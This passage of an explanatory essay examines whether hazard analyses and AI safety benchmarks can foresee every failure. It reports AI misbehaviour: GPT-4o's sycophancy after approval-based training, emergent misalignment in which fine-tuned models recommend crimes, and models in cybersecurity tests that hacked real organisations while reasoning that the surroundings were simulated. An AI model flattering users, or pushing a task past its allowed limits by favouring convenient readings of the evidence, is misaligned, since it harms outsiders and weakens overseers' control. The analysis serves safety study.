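A premortem also makes people less confident in a plan, which could help a team that is satisfied too soon. Collins describes a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott and colleagues, in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an influenza outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its drawbacks did. But when the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. A team that has fixed the failures it imagined may therefore feel safer than it should about any it missed.

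### Unsafe commands instead of broken parts

STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) takes a more structured approach. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it because she thought older methods paid too much attention to parts that break. In their handbook for the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of car ferries in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The cars moved this way on the ferries, so the devices worked as intended and disabled them, and the ferries came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

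For the household robot, an STPA team would start by listing the losses it wants to prevent, such as an injured child, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a child near open stairs. It would then draw the control structure, a diagram of what controls what and what information comes back. The owner commands the robot, the robot's software controls the gripper and wheels, and the cameras send back information about the result.

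For each command, the team then asks when it would be dangerous to give it, not to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The command "lift the box", for example, is dangerous while the box is holding the cellar door shut. Finally, the team asks why the robot might give the command anyway. Leveson calls a controller's internal picture of the situation its process model. The robot's process model doesn't connect the box to the door, and nothing in its camera images would add that connection.

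STPA leads to the cellar door more naturally than FMEA does, because it doesn't require anything to break. It shows the team where to ask questions, but someone still has to think of open stairs as a hazard and realise that a box might be holding a door shut.

Leveson and Thomas go much further, claiming that STPA can identify early in development the unknown unknowns that engineers used to discover only in operation. They say that in every comparison they know of, STPA found everything the older methods found and much more, at lower cost. As evidence, they cite presentations at workshops on the method.

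Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015). They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods to identify software safety requirements, one on each of three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system.

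| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of the types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant. But the three shares add up to 100%, so either no requirement appeared on more than one list or the researchers counted duplicates separately. In both cases, the 44% measures how much the STPA groups wrote compared with the others, not how much all of them missed. The STPA groups found about 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups but took about 23% more time, so much of their advantage may come from extra work.

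*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to a car's forward collision avoidance system and concluded that the results were similar. This is hard to reconcile with the handbook's claim that STPA always finds much more, though the study covered only one system.

The most favourable evidence comes from a comparison at a fertiliser plant, published by Jamal and colleagues in 2022 and described in Leveson's 2026 paper. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP on the equipment that removes carbon dioxide and generated 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The team had not identified that a valve supplying seal gas needed to close when another unit, the methanator, shut down.

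An STPA team then analysed the same design without knowing about the fire. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well. It still anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections the plant later made. According to Leveson, it also found problems the HAZOP had not adequately considered, such as conflicting commands from different controllers and operators' false assumptions about the automation.

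This is impressive, because the STPA team predicted a real event that experts had missed. But the researchers chose a plant where the HAZOP had already missed something, so on the fire, STPA could only match HAZOP or do better. A fair comparison would also include plants where HAZOP had identified the cause of a later incident, to see whether STPA would have missed it. The STPA team may also have benefited from being outsiders, since they had to ask about things that the plant's own experts took for granted. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies have compared STPA with HAZOP, and says that earlier comparisons often used inexperienced STPA teams.

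### What would show that a list is complete?

Even if STPA found more than HAZOP in every comparison, that would not show that it finds every cause of a hazard. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) acknowledges that it is hard to assess whether any such method does. One way would be to compare a method's list with everything that goes wrong over the system's life, but such studies are hard to carry out. Their results would also come too late for anyone deciding whether to switch the system on.

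Some researchers now want AI developers to use STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic method, developers cannot be highly certain that they have missed no significant risk, and so lack strong support for their safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. This is a good argument against casual lists, but it doesn't show that developers who use a systematic method can be certain.

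*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares standard STPA with an extended version for systems that use machine learning. The standard version found only some of the hazards, because its diagram left out control actions during development and inside the learning components. The extended version included them and found more hazards, but it took more time and was more complex. People also draw the extended version's diagram, so even a team that examines every control action in it may miss others that matter.

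## Which failures have AI safety tests missed?

Researchers could check the hospital teams' work because the teams had written down what they expected to go wrong. AI developers rarely publish such lists, but they and academic researchers have published hundreds of benchmarks, and a benchmark shows which failures its designers had in mind.

### What the tests look for

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks and sorts them into Rumsfeld's and Žižek's four boxes. It defines the boxes slightly differently, by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it.

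| Box | What belongs in it | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented risks with established tests | Toxic language | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Risks that people expect but don't fully understand | New ways to get round a model's refusals | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented elsewhere that safety testers overlook | Errors on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody predicted | Harmful behaviour that arises when several models interact | 2 |

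About four in five benchmarks therefore use material prepared in advance to test for a documented risk. A typical one sends the model a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its refusals, and counts how many work. More than two thirds of the 210 benchmarks test only one prompt and one answer at a time, so they can't detect a problem that develops over a long conversation.

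The last row includes two benchmarks, even though they are prepared tests, because of the way researchers used them to search for failures. In one, researchers had a language model write the test questions, and in the other, they let several models interact.

Only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) come with a statement of which risks they leave out. Such a statement takes little effort to write and prevents misunderstandings. If the designers of a jailbreak benchmark say that it excludes manipulation over several turns, nobody should take a good score as evidence that a model resists such manipulation. But even a careful statement can list only the untested failures that the designers know about.

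The counts depend on how Yu and colleagues chose and labelled the benchmarks. They searched conference papers and preprints for the word "benchmark" together with a term such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy", and labelled the results in batches. They found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks and stopped at 210. Two authors practised on ten benchmarks and compared their labels. The team then divided up the work, and a second author checked each person's labels.

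This method works well for finding out what kinds of benchmark exist, but less well for measuring how common each kind is, because a sample doesn't become representative when new patterns stop appearing. The team also reports no agreement score for the coding, and a person who checks a colleague's label may tend to accept it. Yu and colleagues call their exact counts "indicative trends", which seems right. Even many coding errors wouldn't erase the difference between 170 and two, though they might erase the difference between five and two.

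The search also favoured predefined tests, because searching for the word "benchmark" misses most red teaming. The review is good evidence that benchmarks concentrate on listed risks, but not that all AI safety testing does.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve AI companies. These frameworks are published policies on how each company will identify and manage catastrophic risks. Most of the companies monitor between two and four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

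One criterion was whether the company commits to finding risks outside its listed categories, for example through open-ended red teaming. Nine companies scored 0%, and none scored more than 10%, the mark for barely acknowledging a practice. Amazon and G42 suggest that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". OpenAI went further in an earlier version of its framework, where it provided for a dedicated workstream to add new risk categories and acknowledged that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete.

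Some companies did better on a related criterion about new risks after release. Meta describes regular workshops on possible threats and allows for adding new kinds of risk to its assessments, though it doesn't specify the format or timing.

Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote, and companies may do more or less than that. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but got no credit for it because it wasn't in the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. A score of 0% therefore means the company has made no public promise to look for unlisted risks. Its staff may still look for them, but outsiders can't hold the company to it.

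### Sycophancy in ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's testing in unusual detail.

OpenAI had four main kinds of check. Automated evaluations measured skills such as maths, coding and conversation. Safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, but also covered questions about subjects like suicide. Experts talked to the model in what staff called "vibe checks". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one.

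The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. But no test that OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy, even though the risk was known. Staff had been discussing it for some time, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. Researchers there were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work had not become part of the launch process. Outside the company, Yu and colleagues list sycophancy among the behaviours discovered through one of their two exploratory benchmarks.

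Some of the expert testers nearly caught the model's sycophancy. Nobody had asked them to look for it, but they said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against favourable quantitative results and launched the update. A HAZOP team could have recorded such a doubt and assigned someone to investigate it.

The A/B test was also a poor check on this failure. One change in the update was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test then measured the same kind of ratings, among other things. A model trained to win approval could be expected to score well on them, so the good result was weak evidence that its answers deserved approval.

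OpenAI thought the new reward was only part of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. HAZOP has a similar weakness because it focuses on single events.

The company completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after about three days of use, feedback from users and the company's own monitoring had made clear a problem that several kinds of test had missed. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

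The company then added sycophancy to its launch tests and promised to block launches over such problems even when the metrics are good. The promise may be more useful than the new test, because it could also give weight to testers' concerns about problems no one has named yet.

OpenAI did underestimate the growing use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company said it had not seen as much a year earlier. This change would have been harder to put on a list. The failure was familiar, but it had become more dangerous because people were using the product differently. A team that had scored the failure's severity a year before might have needed to score it again.

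### The goblins

Several of OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, a behavior the company probably had no test for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why this happened.

Staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem especially alarming, and a single mention in an answer could even be charming.

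With GPT-5.4, in early 2026, users and staff noticed a larger increase, and a second investigation found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" came with instructions to be playful and to avoid taking serious subjects too seriously. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The rate per response was therefore about

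(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high with the Nerdy personality as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the signal tended to score the answers with those words higher.

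That explains the goblins in Nerdy answers, but a third of the mentions came from other answers. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. The company describes a loop that could spread such a habit. Training rewards a playful answer that happens to mention a goblin, the model then mentions goblins more often, and some of its answers are added to the training data as examples to imitate. When staff searched the training data for the next model, GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

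OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, about four months after the first clear sighting of the goblins. It also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and employees who tested the new model in Codex, its programming tool, immediately noticed the goblins, so the company added an instruction to suppress them.

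At first this was an unforeseen failure in the strict sense, because evaluators could easily have counted mentions of goblins but nobody had noticed that they were worth counting. After November the company knew about the habit and had decided it wasn't urgent, much as an FMEA team sets aside an entry with a low score.

The goblins should get a low severity score, but they were a visible symptom of a more important problem. A reward meant for 2.5% of responses was changing many of the others. A harmful habit could presumably spread the same way, and it might be harder to notice than the goblins.

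### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more serious example of training whose effects spread beyond its subject. They had fine-tuned language models, training finished models a little further on a specialised dataset, to write insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and they discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

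In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice and then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. The model's suggestions had included freelance work and selling valuables before this training, but afterwards its first three were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. The researchers got similar results when they fine-tuned on wrong answers in other fields, and when they used reinforcement learning to reward a model for incorrect information or vulnerable code.

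A standard safety test could easily miss this. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* and also ran StrongREJECT, a common jailbreak benchmark, which gave no strong sign of it. Such benchmarks consist of harmful requests, and the training had left the model's answers to those largely unchanged. The new problem was harmful answers to innocent questions. A developer checking whether bad advice about cars had damaged a model would probably test its advice about cars, and perhaps its refusals, but few would have thought to ask it how to make money.

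This failure was unforeseen, and nobody can say how long it went unnoticed. It didn't begin with a product release, and people may well have fine-tuned models that behaved this way without asking them the questions that would have revealed it.

Several papers from 2026 question how mysterious or robust the effect is. Li and colleagues argue that it is predictable from the training data. They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each prompt, and did the same for the prompts in the harmful training data. They averaged the activity for the training prompts and calculated how far each of the 822 lay from that average:

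distance = 1 − cosine similarity

A prompt's distance from the training data is based on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two sets of numbers point in the same direction. The distance is near zero when the model represents the prompt much like the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts close to the training data drew more harmful answers than distant ones. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew.

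The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues kept the content but changed the format, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average.

This makes the effect less mysterious, but it doesn't mean that anyone should have foreseen it. A tester who already suspects that the training data will do damage can use the distance to predict which prompts will produce the worst answers. The researchers also had to choose prompts that allowed harmful answers and decide to score the answers for "evilness". Somebody who had never heard of emergent misalignment would have had little reason to do any of this. Now that the effect is known, the method could help developers look for it.

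Rao and colleagues found that the effect depends on superficial features of the data. They trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the misalignment, and more training on bad advice didn't bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time.

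OpenAI had earlier reported that 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce a model's misaligned answers to 0%. Rao and colleagues used a different model and different data, so their result doesn't refute OpenAI's. But it suggests that developers should check whether such a repair lasts and whether it depends on something as trivial as the length of the answers.

Models may become misaligned even without harmful training data. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a small model on each of two harmless datasets. One expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the other was scatological. The resulting models gave misaligned answers in 5.88% and 4.52% of their coherent responses, respectively. Some of the misalignment that other researchers attributed to insecure code or bad advice may therefore come from unusual training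 data in general.

The measurements are also fairly unreliable. Researchers usually have another language model judge which answers are misaligned. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Many studies used only about 50 test questions, and some used fewer than ten. A difference of a few percentage points between two studies may therefore not be meaningful.

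Developers can screen their training data for bad advice and insecure code, but that isn't enough if odd but innocuous data can cause the problem too. They then have to test the model after fine-tuning even when the data looks harmless, and ask it about subjects that the data never mentioned. The range of possible questions is almost unlimited.

### Tests that reached real systems

The cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 caused damage themselves. Testers often use capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well a model can hack. The model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine on the test network to retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. Anthropic ran many such exercises with an outside partner, Irregular, and told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

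Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, some of the exercises had internet access. In a few of them, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither company had known about the open connection.

Anthropic found incidents in its own tests only after a competitor disclosed a similar problem. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI said that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began to review about 141,000 of its own test runs, and within a day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It then contacted the affected organisations, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

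This review overlooked a group of runs that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic also changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. The models had written in their reasoning that everything they encountered was part of the simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed this. In September, it withdrew that explanation in a fuller assessment, which concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had pursued the task recklessly.

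Researchers reran the most serious incident from various points. When they edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but still went ahead. It stopped only when the evidence that the surroundings were real was unambiguous.

Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both problems in earlier models and didn't regard the incidents as a new kind of misalignment. But its pre-release tests "did not anticipate them". In particular, it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the exercise's limits.

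Nobody seems to have foreseen the harm to outsiders. Anthropic wrote that a test environment can appear low-risk when everything in it is fictional, and the scoring reflected that view by recording whether the model found the flag. Records of what else the models did were available for months, but nobody examined them closely enough. The household robot's tester could miss the cellar door in the same way.

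Still, people could have imagined this failure in advance. The company itself said that carefully checking every internet connection before the tests, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped expose the problem sooner. The designers of these exercises apparently drew the boundary of the test too narrowly, as did whoever drew the London clinic's diagram.

Anthropic has since built tests that imitate the incidents. In a simulation of the most serious one, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. A safe test has to leave out the real internet, which made the original behaviour dangerous.

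### Unforeseen or untested?

| Case | Who noticed | How long it took | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Users, after some testers had felt uneasy | About three days from the start of the release | Known but untested |
| Creature metaphors | Users and a safety researcher | Noticed by November 2025; about four more months to find and remove the cause | Unforeseen, then known but low priority |
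| Emergent misalignment | Researchers, by accident | Unknown | Unforeseen |
| Cybersecurity tests | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about seven months | Known behaviour in untested conditions; apparently unforeseen harm to outsiders |

Whether a failure counts as foreseen depends on how broadly one describes it. Researchers have long warned that rewards and training data can have unintended effects, and by that description, both the goblins and emergent misalignment were foreseen. The same problem arose with the military contractor who listed "human error". Nobody could have worked out from such general warnings that they should count goblins, or ask a model trained on bad car advice how to make money. For testing, it makes more sense to call both failures unforeseen.

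These cases don't show how often AI safety tests miss something. Calculating that rate would require the total number of failures, including those that tests caught before release and those that nobody has found. Companies rarely write detailed accounts of problems they fixed in time, and other problems go unnoticed. The cybersecurity incidents might still be unnoticed in Anthropic's records if OpenAI had said nothing in July.

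The cases are also a poor guide to which developers test badly. Three of the four come from two companies that published long accounts of their own mistakes. A company that publishes no such accounts would look better on this evidence, whatever its tests have missed.

Surprising failures probably attract more attention than dull ones, so this section may overstate the share of failures that were unforeseen. In the hospital studies, most of what the teams missed was ordinary. The same could be true of AI systems, but to find out, researchers would need to compare a developer's own list of expected failures with a full log of what later went wrong.

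## Can any list, test or proof cover every failure?

OpenAI now tests for sycophancy, and Anthropic has tests that imitate its cybersecurity incidents. Developers can keep adding tests after each surprise, but several theoretical arguments suggest that the tests will never cover every failure. These arguments rest on different assumptions, and some prove less than they appear to.

### Too many combinations

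The simplest argument is about counting. A machine with 20 parts has 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs of parts that could affect each other, and 20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6 = 1,140 groups of three. At five minutes each, a team would need about 16 hours to review the pairs and another 95 hours to review the groups of three.

| Parts | Pairs | Time for all pairs | Triples | Time for all triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
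| 20 | 190 | 16 hours | 1,140 | 95 hours |
| 100 | 4,950 | 413 hours | 161,700 | 13,475 hours |

The last figure is nearly seven years of full-time work. The larger machine has five times as many parts as the smaller one but 142 times as many triples. An FMEA avoids this growth by covering failures one at a time, so it tends to miss combinations.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems, interactions of this kind make serious accidents inevitable, even if rare. The parts of these systems affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see, and one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a control room light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators misread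 the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

The accidents Perrow describes usually start with a few small failures, none disastrous alone. But an interaction can cause trouble even when nothing is broken, as happened on the car ferries in Washington state.

There are too many combinations for a team to examine one by one, but the counting argument doesn't show that many of them are dangerous, and an experienced engineer can often dismiss thousands at once. Designers can also reduce the number. Dividing 100 parts into ten isolated groups of ten leaves only 450 pairs and 1,200 triples within the groups. This works only if the groups are actually isolated, which they weren't at Browns Ferry.

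The count also starts from a list of parts. Engineers could study every combination of the household robot's gripper, wheels, cameras and software without considering the cellar door, because the door isn't part of the robot.

### Objectives that leave something out

An AI system that optimises a score can make a gap in a list more dangerous, because it may change whatever the score leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this for a simple model. In the model, a human always prefers more of each of several attributes of the world, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The human gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until its score is as high as possible.

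Two attributes are enough to show the effect. Let *x* be how much the household robot tidies and *y* how much care it takes with everything else in the room. Its time and energy are limited, so that

*x*² + *y*² = 100

and the owner values *x* + *y*. The robot's objective contains only *x*.

| Tidying (*x*) | Care (*y*) | Value to the owner (*x* + *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
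| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

From *x* = 6, the robot first makes the owner slightly better off. A tester who stopped watching at *x* = 7 would conclude that more optimisation is better. After that the value falls, and the robot ends at *x* = 10 with no care left.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises this ending. If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum. The proof is that if any care were left, the robot could trade some of it for more tidying and score higher.

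That need not be a disaster. Care can't fall below zero in the example, so the owner never gets less than 10, and an owner who started with *x* = 0 and *y* = 10 would end up no worse off. The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall very low. For example, suppose *y* is money, which can turn into debt, and tidying becomes steadily more expensive, so that *y* = 100 − *x*². The total value is 10 at *x* = 10 and −280 at *x* = 20. If the missing attribute can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push the total value below any given level.

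This result applies even if the objective includes 99 of the 100 attributes that people care about, so in the model, a nearly complete list gives no guarantee.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Total value rises at first, levels off and then drops. The same eventually happens with any other pair of attributes.

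The theorems depend on the assumption that the robot never stops optimising. A robot that carries one box and then switches off may do little harm. The attributes in the model also compete, whereas in a real house a tidier floor may be a safer one. The theorems are about objectives rather than tests, but a test becomes part of the objective when developers train a model on its results or keep whichever version scores best. OpenAI did something like this when it rewarded ChatGPT for users' approval.

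One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is for the robot to leave every attribute missing from its objective unchanged, so that any increase in its score is a real gain. Impact penalties are an attempt to do this without naming the attributes. Another remedy is for the human to keep revising the objective. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot could sacrifice a huge amount of something unlisted before the human reacts. The human should then switch the robot off immediately. But if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, the human can make steady progress by always listing the attributes that matter most at the time.

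To do this, the human has to know how much every attribute matters, including those missing from the robot's objective. The omissions in the model are therefore things the human knows about but has not put into the objective. If the human doesn't know about an attribute, nobody will add it in time.

This kind of harm doesn't require competition for resources. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the objective mentions only the box, the robot has no reason to spare the vase. The designers could add a penalty for breaking it, but they couldn't do the same for everything else the robot might disturb. The cellar door is a harder version of this problem because a camera wouldn't show what is at risk, as it would with a vase.

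Designers can also overlook an action instead of an attribute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this an unforeseen maximum. Yudkowsky, in *Unforeseen maximum*, describes a programmer who considers some options, finds that option *X* scores highest on a goal *U*, and likes *X*. The programmer then builds an AI to maximise *U*. But the AI searches a larger set of options and finds *X*′, with

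*U*(*X*′) > *U*(*X*)

even though *X*′ is much worse for people. In the standard example, someone asks for smiles in the hope that the AI will make people happy, and it produces vast numbers of microscopic smiley faces.

A less fanciful example comes from the 2009 Singularity Summit, where the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should seek whatever lets it compress its observations better over time. He expected this to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could meet this goal better by building devices that encrypt very regular data and then reveal the key, which would make a meaningless stream compressible.

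Yudkowsky suggests that people miss such options because they look for ones that are both good and normal. This is a hypothesis about psychology, and the rest of the argument is an unproven warning that doesn't establish how often a bad option scores highest. Still, something similar happened on a small scale when OpenAI used a reward for the "Nerdy" personality to encourage playful answers, and training led the model to mention goblins.

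Banning the bad option may not solve the problem, because the AI's next choice may be almost the same. Yudkowsky prefers to restrict the AI to a set of approved actions, give it limited tasks or make it optimise less hard, but considers each only a partial remedy. With a list of approved actions, people no longer need to list every dangerous one, but they do need to be right that the approved ones are safe. They could be wrong even about a task as ordinary as "carry a box across the room", which they would probably have approved.

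### Outcomes nobody has conceived

Engineers often use probabilities to deal with what they don't know. A probability model starts with a set of possible outcomes and divides 100% among them. An engineer might give a clean delivery 97%, a dropped box 2% and a collision 1%. The open cellar door gets no share because it isn't in the set.

Economists have tried to model what a person is unaware of. In the usual kind of model, a state is a complete description of how the world might be, and a person knows something if it is true in every state they consider possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that models of this kind can't describe unawareness.

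Being unaware is different from being unable to answer a question. A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS, in that the possibility of such a disease had never come up. The economist Oliver Hart, who worked on contracts that can't cover every eventuality, failed to foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway planned for his own house. Dekel and colleagues require three things of anyone who is unaware of a possibility:

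- They don't know that it is true, and they don't know that they don't know.
- They can't know that they are unaware of that particular possibility.
- They are also unaware of being unaware of it.

These seem hard to deny, but in a standard model they lead to a contradiction:

1. Suppose an engineer is unaware of the cellar door problem. Then she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
2. People don't know that they don't know about things they are unaware of. So she doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of the problem.
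3. Nobody can know that they are unaware of this particular problem. So the statement "she doesn't know that she is unaware of the problem" is true in every state.
4. In a standard model, people know whatever is true in every state. So she does know this statement, which contradicts step 2.

The engineer therefore can't be unaware of anything. Dekel and colleagues also tried a weaker assumption, that she has to recognise obvious truths only about things she is aware of. Under that assumption, if she is unaware of one thing, she is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

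The problem is that each state describes the world both as the modeller sees it and as the engineer sees it, although she has never thought of some of what it contains. Dekel and colleagues sketch a solution that adds states representing only her view, in which a statement about the cellar door is neither true nor false. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) also avoids the contradiction, by slightly weakening one of the conditions. Some philosophers argue that even standard models can represent certain other kinds of unawareness.

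The theorem rules out one family of models but leaves open whether people can think about their own ignorance. Dekel and colleagues accept that a person may well know that they are unaware of something. A safety team can sensibly write on its worksheet that the list is probably incomplete, but it can't write down what is missing. Even the richer models can't help with that, because whoever builds the model has to put the missing possibility into it.

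### After the surprise

Once somebody discovers the new outcome, the engineer has to fit it into her probabilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes a rule for this. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, evidence rules out some possibilities and people divide the probability among those that remain. In the opposite case, where the set of possibilities grows, the paper's rule is that the old possibilities keep the same likelihood relative to each other.

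Suppose the engineer learns about the cellar door and decides that it has a 5% chance of causing an accident. The older outcomes now share 95%:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean delivery | 97% | 92.15% |
| Dropped box | 2% | 1.9% |
| Collision | 1% | 0.95% |
| Child reaches the cellar stairs | not in the model | 5% |

A dropped box is still twice as likely as a collision. The rule makes sense if she learns nothing from the discovery about the robot's gripper or wheels. But it doesn't determine the 5%, the number she needs most, and it doesn't help her before the discovery.

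Sometimes a discovery should change the old odds too. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later developed a more general version in which finding a new consequence can rule out states that once seemed possible. Mahtani (2020) goes further, arguing in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no plausible restriction of the general rule gives the right results.

The household robot shows how the rule can fail. Suppose the engineer had also given a 1% chance to "the robot harms someone", because a collision was the only kind of harm she had thought of. She would then have rated harm and a collision as each half as likely as a dropped box. Once she knows about the cellar, she must rate harm as more likely than a collision, so at least one of those ratios has to change. Broad entries such as "human error" make this problem common, because a newly discovered failure often falls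 under an entry already on the list.

Another approach is to include "something else goes wrong" from the start. Many philosophers consider such catch-all entries defective, but in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends orthodox Bayesian reasoning against this objection. De Canson holds that people who become aware of something new are learning to make finer distinctions. The engineer could have given "something else" a probability of 5% and later divided that between the cellar door and whatever remained.

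This is tidy and gives the team a reason to keep some protection in reserve. But somebody has to choose the 5%, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that people would set it too low. Test records can sometimes provide a better figure, under assumptions about how the tests sample the world. Even with an accurate figure, the engineer wouldn't know whether "something else" means a scratched floor or an injured child.

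### What a proof covers

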